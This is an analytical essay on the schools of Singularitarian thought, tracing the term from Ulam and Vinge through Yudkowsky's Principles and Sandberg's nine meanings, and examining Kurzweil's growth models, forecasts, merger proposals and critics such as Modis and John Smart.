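# Schools of Singularitarian thought and how they disagree about what the singularity is and how to reach it

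## What "singularity" and "Singularitarian" have meant

Singularitarianism is the belief that technology will produce greater-than-human intelligence, or a change of comparable size, and that the outcome can be good if people act well beforehand. Its adherents call this transition the singularity, after which human affairs no longer follow their old pattern. The idea spread through mailing lists and websites in the 1990s. Singularitarians have argued ever since about what the singularity is, which technology should bring it about, and whether anyone should hurry it.

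Most of their scenarios involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, unlike a single-purpose system such as a route planner or a chess program. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. The usual path from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, including their own successors, over many generations. *Lexicon of Terms*, a transhumanist glossary, has an entry for "seed AI", a program designed for this. (Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human capacities.) According to the theory behind seed AI, programmers could reach superintelligence by building a program just intelligent enough to rewrite its own code, because each rewrite would leave it better equipped for the next.

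### A word borrowed from mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks to zero. The Polish mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, his 1958 obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence recollection concerns the speed of technological progress and does not mention thinking machines.

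In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes that broad idea of a break in history from a narrower prediction that now often goes by the same name. The narrower prediction is that self-improving AI will bring radical change within a very short time. Bostrom credits the first clear statement of it to the statistician I. J. Good, who called it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

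Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to superhuman minds. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces the modern sense to an article he published in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, ten years before his better-known essay on the subject. Vinge saw the creation of minds greater than our own as a point where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". So by the mid-1980s the word could already refer either to the pace of change or to the point at which people can no longer foresee what comes next.

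### From believer to activist

Both senses reached the Extropians, a libertarian transhumanist circle centered on California. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Bostrom thinks the institute's mailing list mattered more than its conferences. The Observer (1995) reported that the Extropians' theories drew on Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, chaos theory and comic books, and that the group had special handshakes and a small dictionary of invented words. Members also renamed themselves; More had been Max O'Connor, and another notable Extropian went by Mark Plus.

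*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a collection of answers by David Krieger, Max More and others, gives the Extropians' own account of the singularity. It starts from a feedback loop in which a new technology, such as agriculture, supports more people, who then discover the next technology sooner. Physical limits, such as the speed of light, must eventually slow this process, so there is a single moment when progress is fastest, and the FAQ calls that moment the singularity. The FAQ contrasts this with Vinge's horizon and points out a difficulty with his version, since a horizon moves with the observer. Anders Sandberg, then a student in Sweden and a regular on the list, conceded on his website that there was no clear definition. Transhuman Page's *The Singularity* sets Vinge's sense beside the FAQ's and mentions that some transhumanists thought the whole idea mere "technocalyptic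 dreaming".

Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991. The *Lexicon of Terms* gives his meaning as someone who believes the concept of a singularity. Under this definition, a person could be a Singularitarian without doing anything to bring a singularity about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. As early as 1996 he was trying to separate the idea of the singularity from the circle that discussed it. A message from a correspondent signing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quotes him as saying "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon", and as advising people to avoid the word "Extropian" unless they needed it. When he decided to build a movement, he asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word "Singularitarian" because Mark Plus "didn't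 do much with it". Mark Plus agreed, according to a later statement by Yudkowsky that is reproduced on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable "and who works to that end". Believing that a singularity was possible, or even likely, was no longer enough. By December 2001 the word was common enough among Extropians that More (2001), in a message introducing his list of their vocabulary, included it among the obvious entries he still had to add.

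The stricter meaning did not hold for long outside Yudkowsky's circle. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which has a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". Kurzweil uses the word for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, his doesn't require any further action. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry last edited in 2013, records a still looser use, for anyone who predicts a singularity. It also records Yudkowsky's suggestion, possibly a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the word means holding a connected set of views about the possible emergence of AGI, which is fairly close to Mark Plus's meaning. Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) judged that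 few people wanted the label, and itself preferred "transhumanism" as the public word for such hopes.

### The Principles of 2000

Yudkowsky dated his document January 1, 2000, and revised it to version 1.0.2 in April 2001. He marked four of its principles as definitional after trying to find tests that would apply to every Singularitarian, including AIs. The other principles describe what Singularitarians tend to think, and he allowed that people could reject them and still be Singularitarians.

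The principle of *Singularity* concerns what Singularitarians are working toward, which Yudkowsky deliberately leaves open. A Singularitarian may expect the singularity to be comprehensible or incomprehensible, with or without a feedback loop, and may even define it as drastic change from accelerated progress rather than from greater intelligence.

Yudkowsky treats *activism* as a matter of degree. He rates helping when an opportunity turns up as roughly 25 percent activism, looking for opportunities as 50 percent, and planning and creating them as 80 percent. He grants that for many people at the time activism amounted to waiting for something to do, but he still required the will to act.

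Under Yudkowsky's principle of *Ultratechnology*, the singularity must be a natural event that people cause by technical means. His test is whether a proposed method is more like pressing a button, which qualifies, or chanting a spell, which doesn't. AI, surgery on neurons and brain-computer interfaces all pass. A new philosophy of life fails, however wise it makes its followers, because greater-than-human intelligence requires better hardware. People may want the singularity for religious reasons if they keep those reasons out of the engineering.

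The principle of *globalism* excludes people who want a singularity only for themselves. Yudkowsky compares "Singularitarian" with "libertarian". A man who wants liberty only for himself might be just as happy to support a dictatorship if he gets to be the dictator. Likewise, a woman who hopes to be the first person uploaded into a computer and to leave everyone else behind is aiming at a singularity but is not a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky calls her a posthumanist. Globalism does not require altruism or even optimism. Although the movement hoped to save the world, the principle allows for a Singularitarian who expects superintelligence to exterminate humanity and wants it built anyway, so long as that person expects to die too. Some later thinkers have held this view.

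Yudkowsky left the nature of the event open, so he needed a reason to think that people with such different expectations could work together. His reason was that what Singularitarians believe about the singularity "shouldn't make such a large difference to our actions". In his examples, one believer expects economic growth fast enough to end poverty and hunger. Another expects the mass of the planet to become tiny computers in which every human lives in a private paradise, and a third expects everyone to become a godlike being with universes to spare. The fourth thinks it is pointless to predict anything beyond the event. Yudkowsky writes that all four should probably divide their effort in about the same way.

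He immediately qualifies this by saying that, in practice, the dream of a singularity shapes the personality of whoever holds it. His claim is therefore about what a rational Singularitarian would do, and actual ones may do otherwise. His choice of cases is a larger problem. The believers in his examples disagree about how much will change and how well anyone can predict what comes after the singularity, but none of them thinks that speed makes disaster more likely, or that one technology is safe and another deadly.

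Yet Yudkowsky held such a view himself. Later in the same document, he writes that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, will inevitably lead to a short planetwide war, so AI research must succeed first. He also reports having seen the reverse argument, that nanotechnology is the key to the future and a superhuman AI would exterminate humanity. People who hold these two opinions will divide their money and labor differently. Yudkowsky offers them a truce in which neither camp tries to suppress the other's technology.

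If the claim about action is right, readers of Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky should end up supporting much the same projects at much the same pace, whatever they imagine will follow the singularity. Whether they do depends on what each school fears as well as what it expects, and the Principles contain little guidance on handling different fears.

### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 Yudkowsky had lost patience with people who confused the different ideas of the singularity. In a post that year on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he divided singularity thinking into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

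Accelerating change is the school of Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because advances lead to further advances, while people intuitively expect the next few decades to resemble the last few. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so it is possible to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known version.

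Vinge represents the view that the singularity is a prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon" after the boundary of a black hole. All progress so far has come from human brains. The core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past and will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong form is that nobody can know what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.

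Yudkowsky names Good and himself as advocates of the intelligence explosion. If intelligence produces technology and technology can raise intelligence, each can keep improving the other. For example, people with better brains would design better brain interfaces, which would improve their brains further. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

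Yudkowsky says that the core claims support one another. Self-feeding technological change makes it more likely that someone will build a smarter mind, such a mind would speed up the change further, and both are reasons to expect a strange future. The strong claims, however, conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The forecaster contradicts the strong prediction horizon by claiming to know what minds smarter than his own will do. He also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, which holds that progress after that point would run at the speed of electronics and outpace the old curve. The strong horizon and the strong explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because if the future beyond smarter minds is absolutely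 unpredictable, nobody can know that it begins with a rapid climb to superintelligence.

These schools of thought also include people outside the movement. Good and Vinge supplied two of the movement's central ideas, but neither was an activist for a singularity, and neither was a Singularitarian by the 2000 definition. A person who agrees with Good's argument must share his expectation about machines but need not try to build them.

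Yudkowsky rejected other definitions because he thought a school needs premises and conclusions, and he singled out the Extropians' definition of the singularity as the moment of fastest progress. This was slightly unfair to the FAQ, which does argue from feedback and physical limits to a peak, though it doesn't explain why the peak would matter. Sandberg, by then at Oxford, surveyed a wider range of definitions in 2010. *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings found in the literature and names people who hold them.

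| Meaning | What happens | Holders named by Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
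| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence, by whatever route | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organization appears, such as a higher level of control or posthuman successors | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
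| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings growing payoffs and growing instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics | Didier Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Extropian FAQ, T. Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any; possibly the physicist Frank Tipler |

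Sandberg, too, thinks that most of the discussion falls into three groups, and he credits Bostrom with noticing them in 1998, well before Yudkowsky's post. He adds distinctions that apply across the whole table. Takeoff may be local, with one entity or small group rapidly gaining capability, or dispersed across the whole economy. It may also happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Two people can therefore agree on an "intelligence explosion" while one pictures a weekend in a single laboratory and the other a century of industrial growth.

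### When a growth curve reaches infinity

Several of these meanings concern growth, and Sandberg uses a short equation to show how much depends on one assumption:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge and X′ is the rate at which it grows. The constant g sets the general pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps people produce more.

If g = 0.05 and X starts at 1, with time measured in years, knowledge initially grows at 5 percent a year for any value of φ. The percentage growth rate at any later time is g multiplied by X^(φ−1). With φ = 1, the rate stays at 5 percent forever, which is ordinary exponential growth. With φ = 0.5, it falls as knowledge accumulates, reaching 2.5 percent when X = 4. With φ = 1.5, it rises, reaching 10 percent when X = 4.

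| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The last column follows from simple arithmetic. With φ = 1.5, the first doubling takes about 11.7 years, and each later doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to exactly 40 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before that date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. It occurs for any φ above 1, though weaker feedback postpones it. With φ = 1.1 and the same starting values, it occurs at 200 years. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite time, so anyone who speaks of exponential growth "reaching" a singularity must mean something other than infinity.

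Some economists have treated the infinity as a reason to reject φ above 1. Sandberg cites a paper that follows Robert Solow, a founder of growth theory, in holding that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. The paper also requires that knowledge did not start from zero at a definite past date, which excludes φ below 1 and leaves exponential growth as the only candidate. Sandberg replies that nobody should expect such an abstract model to hold forever. An equation can fit the present and near future well but fail later, when something it leaves out begins to matter. On this reading, the date at which the curve goes to infinity indicates that the model will stop applying by then, probably because growth will have shifted to a different regime. The date does not show what that regime will be or predict an infinite amount of anything.

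Sandberg describes an example from population growth, a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people produce more inventions and more inventions feed more people. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its square, the case φ = 2, and reaches infinity at a definite date. Actual population growth fell below that kind of curve in the 1970s. Heylighen attributes this to parents beginning to have fewer children and invest more in each one, a choice that Kremer's equations don't include.

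## Accelerating change and Kurzweil's merger with machines

Kurzweil accepts that any single growth process eventually slows, as population growth did when parents changed their behavior. Rabbits that reach Australia multiply until food and space run out, and a given way of building computers improves until it reaches its physical limits. But he thinks technology as a whole keeps accelerating, because engineers replace each exhausted method with a new one.

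Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counts five paradigms, or methods, of computing: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He compared all five paradigms by plotting the speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On the logarithmic scale he used, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

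Kurzweil argues that technology accelerates because each generation of it helps to make the next. In his contribution to Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), he recalls that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used workstations that worked out many of the details. Innovators also try to improve things by multiples, so their gains compound. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, which speeds up the growth further. Kurzweil grants that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but he calculates that civilization will not approach that limit this century.

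If Kurzweil is right, a forecaster doesn't need to know which invention comes next. Critics of the Human Genome Project calculated that it would take thousands of years at its early scanning speeds, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Kurzweil thinks most experts make the same mistake of assuming a constant rate of progress, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view.

Kurzweil is less careful when he applies this to progress in general. In his 2001 essay, he claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure is correct only if each decade runs from the start at the rate it should reach at its end. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years. A larger problem is that general progress, unlike the price of a calculation, has no unit in which anyone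 can measure it.

### How the model gives double exponential growth

Kurzweil's mathematical model has two main quantities. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have:

V = aW

W′ = bV

Here a and b are constants, and W′ is the rate at which knowledge grows. Substituting the first equation into the second gives W′ = abW. With k = ab, the solution is W = W₀e^(kt), where W₀ is the starting stock of knowledge. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

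His data showed the doubling time getting shorter, so he added a second process. Total spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, at a rate r. Researchers now learn in proportion to all the computing power that the money buys, which is N times V:

N = N₀e^(rt)

W′ = bNV = ke^(rt)W

In this version k stands for abN₀. Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge, W′/W, is ke^(rt), so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Integrating from time zero gives the logarithm of W/W₀ as (k/r)(e^(rt) − 1), and therefore:

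W = W₀ exp[(k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's essay and Sandberg's summary of it both give a different solution, whose exponent grows with the square of time. That can't be right, because its growth rate would rise only linearly.

Suppose that k and r are both 5 percent a year and W starts at 1. Without the growth in spending, knowledge reaches 2.7 after 20 years, 7.4 after 40 and 20 after 60. With the growth in spending, it reaches 5.6, then about 600, then about 190 million. But knowledge stays finite at every date, so the model contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) says that his metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, which outsiders have trouble seeing past, although densities there are finite. He does not think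 the difficulty is absolute, and he has written at length about life after the singularity.

Sandberg asks why spending should grow at a fixed rate regardless of what people learn. A more knowledgeable economy would presumably be richer and could buy more computers. If spending rises even slightly with knowledge, say as W^0.1, the model becomes X′ = gX^φ with φ = 1.1, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil resisted this step in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He argued that the internet's value to him grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value to n users is about n log n, which again gives double exponential growth. He also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster.

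The model also fails to explain the curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers, though the curve itself may describe them well. The curve's growth rate rises by about 1.2 percent a year. In the model, the growth rate rises exactly as fast as spending on computing, so spending should also have grown by 1.2 percent a year, but it grew much faster. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the 2005 book's argument, Kurzweil expected annual spending to rise from over $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, which is more than 9 percent a year.

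### What should happen in 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's first date is 2029, when he expects a machine to pass a strict Turing test by conversing in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a human. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he says he made this prediction in 1999 and repeated it in 2005. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they made harder than usual. He thinks that by the time a machine passes, it will surpass the best humans in most fields and will have to hide this from the judges. He has also made broader claims for the same year. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

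Kurzweil bases the date of 2045 on a calculation about hardware. In the 2005 book, he puts the capacity of all living human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world then spends $1 trillion a year on computers, each year's new machines will match the capacity of all human brains together. He does not count this as the singularity, because he thinks it will not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new machines to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

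AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil doesn't explain why a billionfold excess would transform the world when equality would not. The billionfold figure could serve as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should surely have happened, but it doesn't identify a particular event. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil agrees that intelligence needs software, and expects researchers to get it by studying the brain with scanners whose resolution doubles every year. AI Impacts notes that he never compares the pace of this research with the pace of hardware progress, so he has not shown that the software and hardware will arrive together.

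His later descriptions of 2045 focus more on people than machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his prediction that people will raise their intelligence "a billion fold" by joining with the AI they have built. In the 2024 book, he predicts that we will extend our minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. His 2005 calculation, divided among the ten billion people he assumes, gives a billion brains' worth of new computing per person per year. If these figures measure the same thing, Kurzweil seems to have kept the date but lowered the multiple, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more.

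Kurzweil reports in 2024 that computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. At that pace, going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second, a billionfold increase, would take 30 doublings, or 40 years. Even if his figure of 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s proves right, the hardware in his 2005 argument would not arrive until around 2070. He nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

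### How the forecasts have done

The same sixteen-month doubling time is evidence against double exponential growth. Kurzweil says that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as it did in 2005. The formula in his 2001 essay gives an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, with a doubling time of eleven months by the end. The actual doubling time was longer than the one year he reported in 2001. An average over eighteen years can't show how the pace varied, but it gives no sign of the acceleration that he built the second half of his model to explain.

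At the current pace, a twentyfold error delays Kurzweil's timeline by only about six years. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that large errors in his estimate of the brain's capacity would move his dates by only a few years. Errors in the growth rate are more serious because they compound every year until 2045.

The dates he set for several of his other forecasts have passed. The first forecast in the table comes from *Accelerating Intelligence*, and the other three come from the 2001 essay.

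| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computers "disappear", and glasses and contact lenses write displays onto the retina | 2009 | People still used screens |
| A supercomputer matches one human brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | The fastest machine of 2010 managed about an eighth of this; one passed it in 2013 |
| Computers read on their own and understand what they have read | By 2020 | Language models could answer questions about ordinary text by then, though people dispute whether they understood it |
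| $1,000 buys the capacity of one human brain | About 2023 | Computing per dollar grew about a twentieth as much after 2005 as his formula implied |

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 forecasts for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and counted 86 percent of them as correct or nearly so. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade forecasts from the same book, and they gave Kurzweil much lower marks for 2009 than he had. In a later round, volunteers judged more than half of his forecasts for 2019 false. Part of the gap probably comes from different standards for success. A generous grader can pass a forecast if a device exists in a laboratory or a few shops by the due date, even if most readers would have taken the forecast to be about everyday life.

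On this record, Kurzweil is better at predicting how much computing a dollar will buy than how people will live. His theory should roughly lead us to expect this, since only the hardware has a curve to extend. More curves wouldn't necessarily strengthen his case. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges the many exponential charts in the 2005 book but argues that Kurzweil cherry-picked them and left out the technologies that didn't follow his law.

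### Modis and the milestones of history

To show that change has accelerated since long before computers, Kurzweil needed a measure that covered everything from the first cells to the internet. He took his data from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who became one of his sharpest critics.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes gathering lists of turning points from various sources and finding that the 302 events bunched into 28 clusters, from the big bang to the internet. He treated each cluster as one milestone, assumed that all milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. So the shorter the wait for the next milestone, the more change the last one must have brought. For example, 997 years separate the cluster containing Greek democracy from the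 next cluster, but only 316 years separate the printing press from the steam engine. By this measure, the printing press cluster brought about three times as much change as the Greek democracy cluster.

Modis fitted a logistic curve, an S-curve with a ceiling, to the total amount of change. On this fit, change was fastest in the mid-1990s, and the next milestones should come in 2033 and 2078. Kurzweil replotted the data and, as Sandberg recounts, concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade.

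Modis (2006) replied in *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, that Modis's own lists were never fully independent. One had reached him without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other lists had heavily influenced both. A third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the lists as if it were another source, and claimed to have fifteen independent ones. He also offered R², a measure of correlation, as proof that his exponential curves fitted the data. Modis objects that R² can be high even when a curve is far from the data, because two straight lines with completely different slopes correlate perfectly.

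These criticisms of the data are convincing, but they weaken Modis's curve as much as Kurzweil's. A logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential one at first. Modis calculates that when growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the exponential is only 15 percent higher than the logistic. Nobody can measure "change" since the big bang that accurately. Modis concedes that the logistic fit was only a little better and that the uncertainties are too great to take such fits seriously. A logistic curve also has one more adjustable number than an exponential, which makes a close fit easier.

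Modis also tried an exponential. It put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The wait roughly halves at each milestone, so the waits add up to a finite time. These predictions failed, but that is little evidence against Kurzweil's view, because he makes the much weaker claim that the rate of change doubles each decade, and Modis puts the uncertainty of the date at more than 20 years.

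Modis also raises the simpler possibility that lists of great events crowd toward the present because people remember recent events better than distant ones. When an acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook, Modis wondered whether anyone would have heard of it in a thousand years. If memory alone produces the crowding, people in every century would have seen themselves as living near a singularity. Neither man's curve can rule this out, because both start from lists written in the late twentieth century.

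Modis also argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. When one S-curve takes over from another, he says, the whole series forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees that growth must end, but they disagree about how far away the limit is, and Modis's argument on this point is weaker. He correctly notes that an exponential curve has no "knee" where it suddenly turns upward, since the apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph. Yet he estimates where the knee fell in three past cases, such as American oil production, and concludes that growth after it can't exceed a factor of 100.

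Modis set the ceilings in his own forecasts too low. In 2012 he thought that internet use had reached its limit in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. Both have since passed 90 percent. He also expected the number of transistors per microprocessor, then about 3 billion, to grow less than eightfold, but in 2021 Apple sold a processor with 57 billion. So Modis shows that Kurzweil has not proved his general acceleration, but he can't show that technology is about to slow down.

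### Joining people to their machines

Unlike many other Singularitarians, Kurzweil expects people to become superintelligent themselves. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides the transition into three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, where he mainly discusses human-level AI. Biotechnology comes first because it can keep people from dying of disease and aging before the other technologies arrive. Nanotechnology then provides robots the size of blood cells. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicts that by about 2030 billions of these robots will travel through the brain's capillaries and scan every relevant detail, giving engineers a design for intelligent software.

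Today's language models learned from enormous quantities of text, with little help from brain scans. Kurzweil mentioned in 2001 that neural networks might learn by reading the world's literature, but he thought copying the brain was the more compelling plan. The success of language models supports his date for human-level AI but weakens the link between that date and the merger, since building such an AI no longer requires the tools for getting inside a living brain.

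Those tools are still essential to the merger. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He expects the artificial part of each mind to soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by 2045. He concludes that AI will be an extension of people and not a competitor. The schools disagree about whether merging would be safer than building separate machine minds.

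Kurzweil has also given a good reason to doubt that anyone would survive merging with machines. In an essay included in *Celebrating* (2020), a web collection for the 2005 book's fifteenth anniversary, he imagines that someone makes a perfect copy of him while he sleeps. The copy is clearly not him, since he is still lying there, so destroying the original would kill him. Replacing his brain piece by piece has the same result as copying him and destroying the original, which suggests that gradual replacement would kill him too. However, the body constantly replaces its own molecules, and nobody regards that as death. Kurzweil admits that he can't resolve the puzzle, though he expects most of every mind to be artificial within decades.

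In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who radically enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. Kurzweil also appears in the article, as an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on connections between brains and computers. He remains hopeful, but his remarks, from November 2026, stretch the idea of merging. He says that people have already put language and purpose into a machine and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". If an AI in a data center counts as an expansion of humanity because humans made it, then some of the merger has already happened without implants. But that kind of merger would not give individuals the greater intelligence that Kurzweil promised for 2045.

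### Staying alive, and giving up very little

In *Celebrating*, Kurzweil compares invention to surfing, since an inventor has to catch the wave at the right time. He says most inventors fail because they bring out a working product when the market isn't ready, and he originally studied technology trends to get his own timing right. Someone who thinks of progress as a wave will put more effort into being ready for it than into speeding it up.

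For Kurzweil, being ready for the singularity includes staying alive until it happens. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, which advises readers to use existing medicine and careful habits to last until biotechnology can extend their lives, and then to use biotechnology to last until nanotechnology can extend them indefinitely. The value of this advice depends heavily on his timeline, because many of his older readers will miss the technology if it comes 25 years later than he expects. Kurzweil has also tried to prepare business and political leaders, partly through Singularity University, which he helped to found.

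Kurzweil takes the dangers seriously. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would give small groups, or even self-replicating machines, the power to cause enormous destruction, and he proposed that humanity relinquish the most dangerous research. Kurzweil often appeared opposite Joy as the optimist, but he recalls that he usually ended up defending Joy's view of what was possible. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that, because progress was accelerating, a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take only 25 years.

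Kurzweil disagreed with the remedy. In the 2005 book, he distinguishes broad relinquishment of whole fields from "fine-grained" relinquishment of only narrow, especially dangerous lines of work. He argues that abandoning whole fields would mean giving up cures for disease along with the weapons, and that only a totalitarian government could enforce it. He also argues that research would continue in secret among the people least likely to be careful, while responsible scientists would lack the knowledge to build defenses. He raised similar objections in 2023 to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

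An example of narrow relinquishment would be a rule against building nanomachines that can copy themselves in the wild. Kurzweil and Joy agreed on another in October 2005, when they wrote jointly in *The New York Times* against the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Narrow relinquishment works best where the dangerous item is easy to separate from useful ones, as a single genome is. It is harder to apply to AI, because the general ability that makes a system useful can also make it dangerous.

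For everything else Kurzweil relies on defense. The 2005 book proposes a program of protective technologies and discusses how to guard against unfriendly AI. He compares the general problem to computer viruses, which people have kept under control by improving their defenses as the attacks improved. In 2024 he adds that if humanity fails to meet the challenges ahead, "our very survival is in question". He therefore believes that the acceleration is close to inevitable but that its outcome is not. Activists still have a good deal to do, nearly all of it protecting people from the technology rather than speeding it up.

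### John Smart and development

John Smart, founder of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, gives activists a smaller role. He borrows a distinction from biology between evolution, which is unpredictable and produces variety, and development, which follows a reliable course to a predictable result. Identical twins have different fingerprints, but both grow a heart and two lungs on much the same schedule. Smart thinks the history of the universe contains both processes. In his view, the details of each culture and invention come from evolution, whereas the rise of ever faster and denser computation is part of development and would happen on any suitable planet.

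Kurzweil argues that progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to make the next. Smart adds a reason why this acceleration might be hard to stop. A developing embryo can correct for many injuries, and he thinks advancing civilizations have a similar resilience, so plagues and wars tend to leave behind stronger defenses. In his view, humans can choose between better and worse paths and reduce the suffering along the way, but they have little influence over where the paths lead. On this view, neither an activist who hurries the singularity nor an opponent who resists it will make much difference.

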